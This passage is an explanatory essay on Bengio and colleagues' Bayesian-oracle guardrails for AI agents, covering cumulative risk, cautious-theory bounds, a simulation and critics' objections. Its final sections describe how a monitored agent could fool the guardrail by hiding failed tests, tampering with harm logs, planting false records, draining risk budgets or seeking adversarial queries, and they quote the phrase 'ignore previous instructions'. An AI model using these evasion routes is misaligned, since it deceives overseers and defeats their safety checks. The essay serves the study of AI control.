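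Each check starts from the risk that earlier releases have already created, so no single check shows the whole increase. A second rule that limited the total probability of harm to 0.1 would block the 48th release in this example. But if the limit applies only to the harm from each action, risks still accumulate. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, would cause harm with a probability of 0.93.

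The 2026 safety argument deals with accumulation by assuming a guardrail-adequacy condition:

a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe.

Here Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior and H is the harmful event. The left side is the increase in the log-odds of H over a whole deployment when the guardrail uses the exact posterior, compared with never releasing anything. The right side is the largest increase the designers will accept. Bengio and colleagues state that this condition does not follow from the rule for single releases. A perfect predictor would not remove the problem, because the condition already applies to a guardrail that uses the exact posterior.

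Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the acceptable increase in risk among the releases. If the total is 1 on a natural-log scale and the company expects 50 releases, each may add at most 0.02, and a 0.1 percent risk can rise only to about 0.27 percent. This works if the total effect is the sum of the separate effects, but some actions that are nearly harmless separately are disastrous together. Another option is a running budget that each release draws on, but the monitored agent could exhaust it on unimportant actions and leave nothing for an urgent repair. They leave the design of such budgets to future work.

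### Using a cautious but plausible theory

Averaging over theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose the patch has a 0.55 risk of interrupting a service under a theory with a posterior weight of 0.05, and a 0.05 risk under a theory with a weight of 0.95. The average risk is 0.075, so the guardrail approves the patch. If the less likely theory is true, more than half of such patches will interrupt a service. An agent could deliberately look for actions whose risk is hidden in this way.

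In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote can miss a danger if that member is in the minority. Always following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but that member's theory may be very implausible. The paper therefore looks for a theory that is both cautious and plausible, and uses that theory's estimate as an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

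The first bound assumes that observations are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and takes its estimate from the theory with the largest product. As data accumulate, the true theory eventually has more weight than any other. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability.

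The paper does not say how much data this takes, and until then the rule can be less cautious than the average. In the patch example, the reassuring theory has a product of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, while the alarming one has 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275, so the guardrail uses the reassuring theory and estimates the risk at 0.05.

The i.i.d. assumption is also unrealistic for a guardrail, because the agent's earlier actions affect what happens next. The second bound does not need this assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps the alarming theory, estimates the probability of harm at 0.55, and blocks the patch.

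Let δ be the acceptable probability that the bound ever fails. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight does not increase on average. The probability that this weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. As long as it stays above that value, the true theory remains in the set.

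### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds require the prior to give the true theory some weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. Suppose the two theories give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each head then multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 tosses, an excess of 20 heads over tails is not unusual, but it makes the odds more than 3,000 to 1. As the tosses continue, the posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

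With i.i.d. data, the weight at least settles on the theories closest to the truth, but here both theories are equally close. Even the theory closest overall can be wrong about harm.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues make the same kind of assumption for the Scientist AI. They defend it by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. But such a broad prior gives each long theory very little weight, so the second bound requires a very small α. If the true theory has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ is 0.05, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The set can then include theories about 100 bits longer than the best one. Some of these probably fit every record but add a single exception, such as that the next patch will destroy the database, and a guardrail that acted on them would block nearly everything.

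### The cost in blocked actions

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten arms of a slot machine, each with ten random yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features paid, so the predictor had 1,024 possible lists to consider. The machine exploded if a single payout was too high, which made the best-paying arms the most dangerous. The agent favored arms it expected to pay well. Each episode lasted at most 25 choices, and the results cover 10,000 episodes.

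With α close to 0, the guardrail based on the second bound rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average. The guardrail based on the first bound was about as restrictive as the one based on the second bound with a low α.

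The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious theory gives a better balance of safety and usefulness than averaging. It also makes the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the true list was always among the 1,024 candidates and the agent didn't try to mislead the guardrail.

Commenters on LessWrong had anticipated this problem in a discussion of *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, an earlier outline of the idea. One argued that a system that stops whenever any low-probability theory predicts harm would never act, because "predict harm whenever a human wouldn't understand what's going on" is not an especially improbable theory. Another thought that a system that never acted would not be dangerous in itself, but that its programmers would probably keep making it less cautious until it did something useful.

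A third objection in the discussion was that a small ensemble of separately trained networks might work as well as the full posterior. If each network amounts to one random draw from the posterior, four networks would miss a theory with a weight of 0.05 about 81 percent of the time, but 100 networks would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. A full posterior would still help with theories of much lower weight, but the commenter expected that some theory at those weights would always predict harm, so the problem of paralysis would return.

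The commenters also thought the proposal still faced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A defender replied that the system could consider many interpretations of harm and act cautiously if any plausible one predicted harm. Critics answered that considering enough interpretations to be safe could make the system useless. The co-author who presented Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper on the Alignment Forum agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

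One way to reduce the drawbacks of stopping is to ask for help instead. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when uncertainty makes its own plans look risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks toward zero. It also proves that the agent's own planning will not cause any given event that is simple to describe before a mentor has caused it. A company would need mentors who can handle the difficult cases. The paper leaves computable versions of the agent to future work.

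### Who supplies the evidence

A monitored agent can also influence the evidence behind the predictor's estimates. Suppose again that the two theories about the patch are equally probable. If an agent ran only three test installations and reported that none caused an interruption, the estimated risk would fall from 0.3 to just below the threshold. But an agent that keeps testing until it has three successes, and leaves out the failures, can always submit the same report.

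Contextualization offers some protection, because the predictor has to account for why the agent submitted the report. If the predictor assigns a 50 percent probability to the agent having left out failures, the estimate falls only to about 0.24 and the guardrail blocks the patch. The estimate would fall below 0.1 only if the predictor assigned a probability above 99.5 percent to the agent having reported every test.

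Bengio and colleagues expect the same distinction between claims and facts to help against prompt injection. If a proposal contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor treats them as text that someone wrote, not as a command. False records planted in the training data likewise show only that a source made a claim. But they acknowledge that this does not rule out attacks that systematically affect the training data or the system that contextualizes it. Measurements and program outputs are a likely target because they can enter the data as facts. An agent that controls the machine running the tests might be able to get a false result recorded as a fact.

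The 2024 paper considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the log will show harm. No data can distinguish them while the log is accurate. Suppose they start with equal weight, and the agent then disables the log while ten patches go ahead, each with a 0.3 risk of causing an interruption. The log shows no interruptions, an outcome to which the second theory gave a probability of 1 and the first only 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. The first theory's weight falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent, although the company needs that theory to predict actual harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the log first fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

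Contextualization also does not correct the network's own errors. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which can change an answer without giving any good reason for the change. The network might output 0.05 for an oddly worded proposal when the exact posterior, given the same words, would be 0.3.

The 2026 safety argument excludes adversarial queries, and its accuracy claims would be hard to extend to them. Bengio and colleagues show that unjustified confidence becomes rare across the questions that arise in deployment, assuming the predictor converges to the posterior on those questions. They accept that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. A monitored agent that searches for such questions could make them a large share of what the guardrail has to answer.
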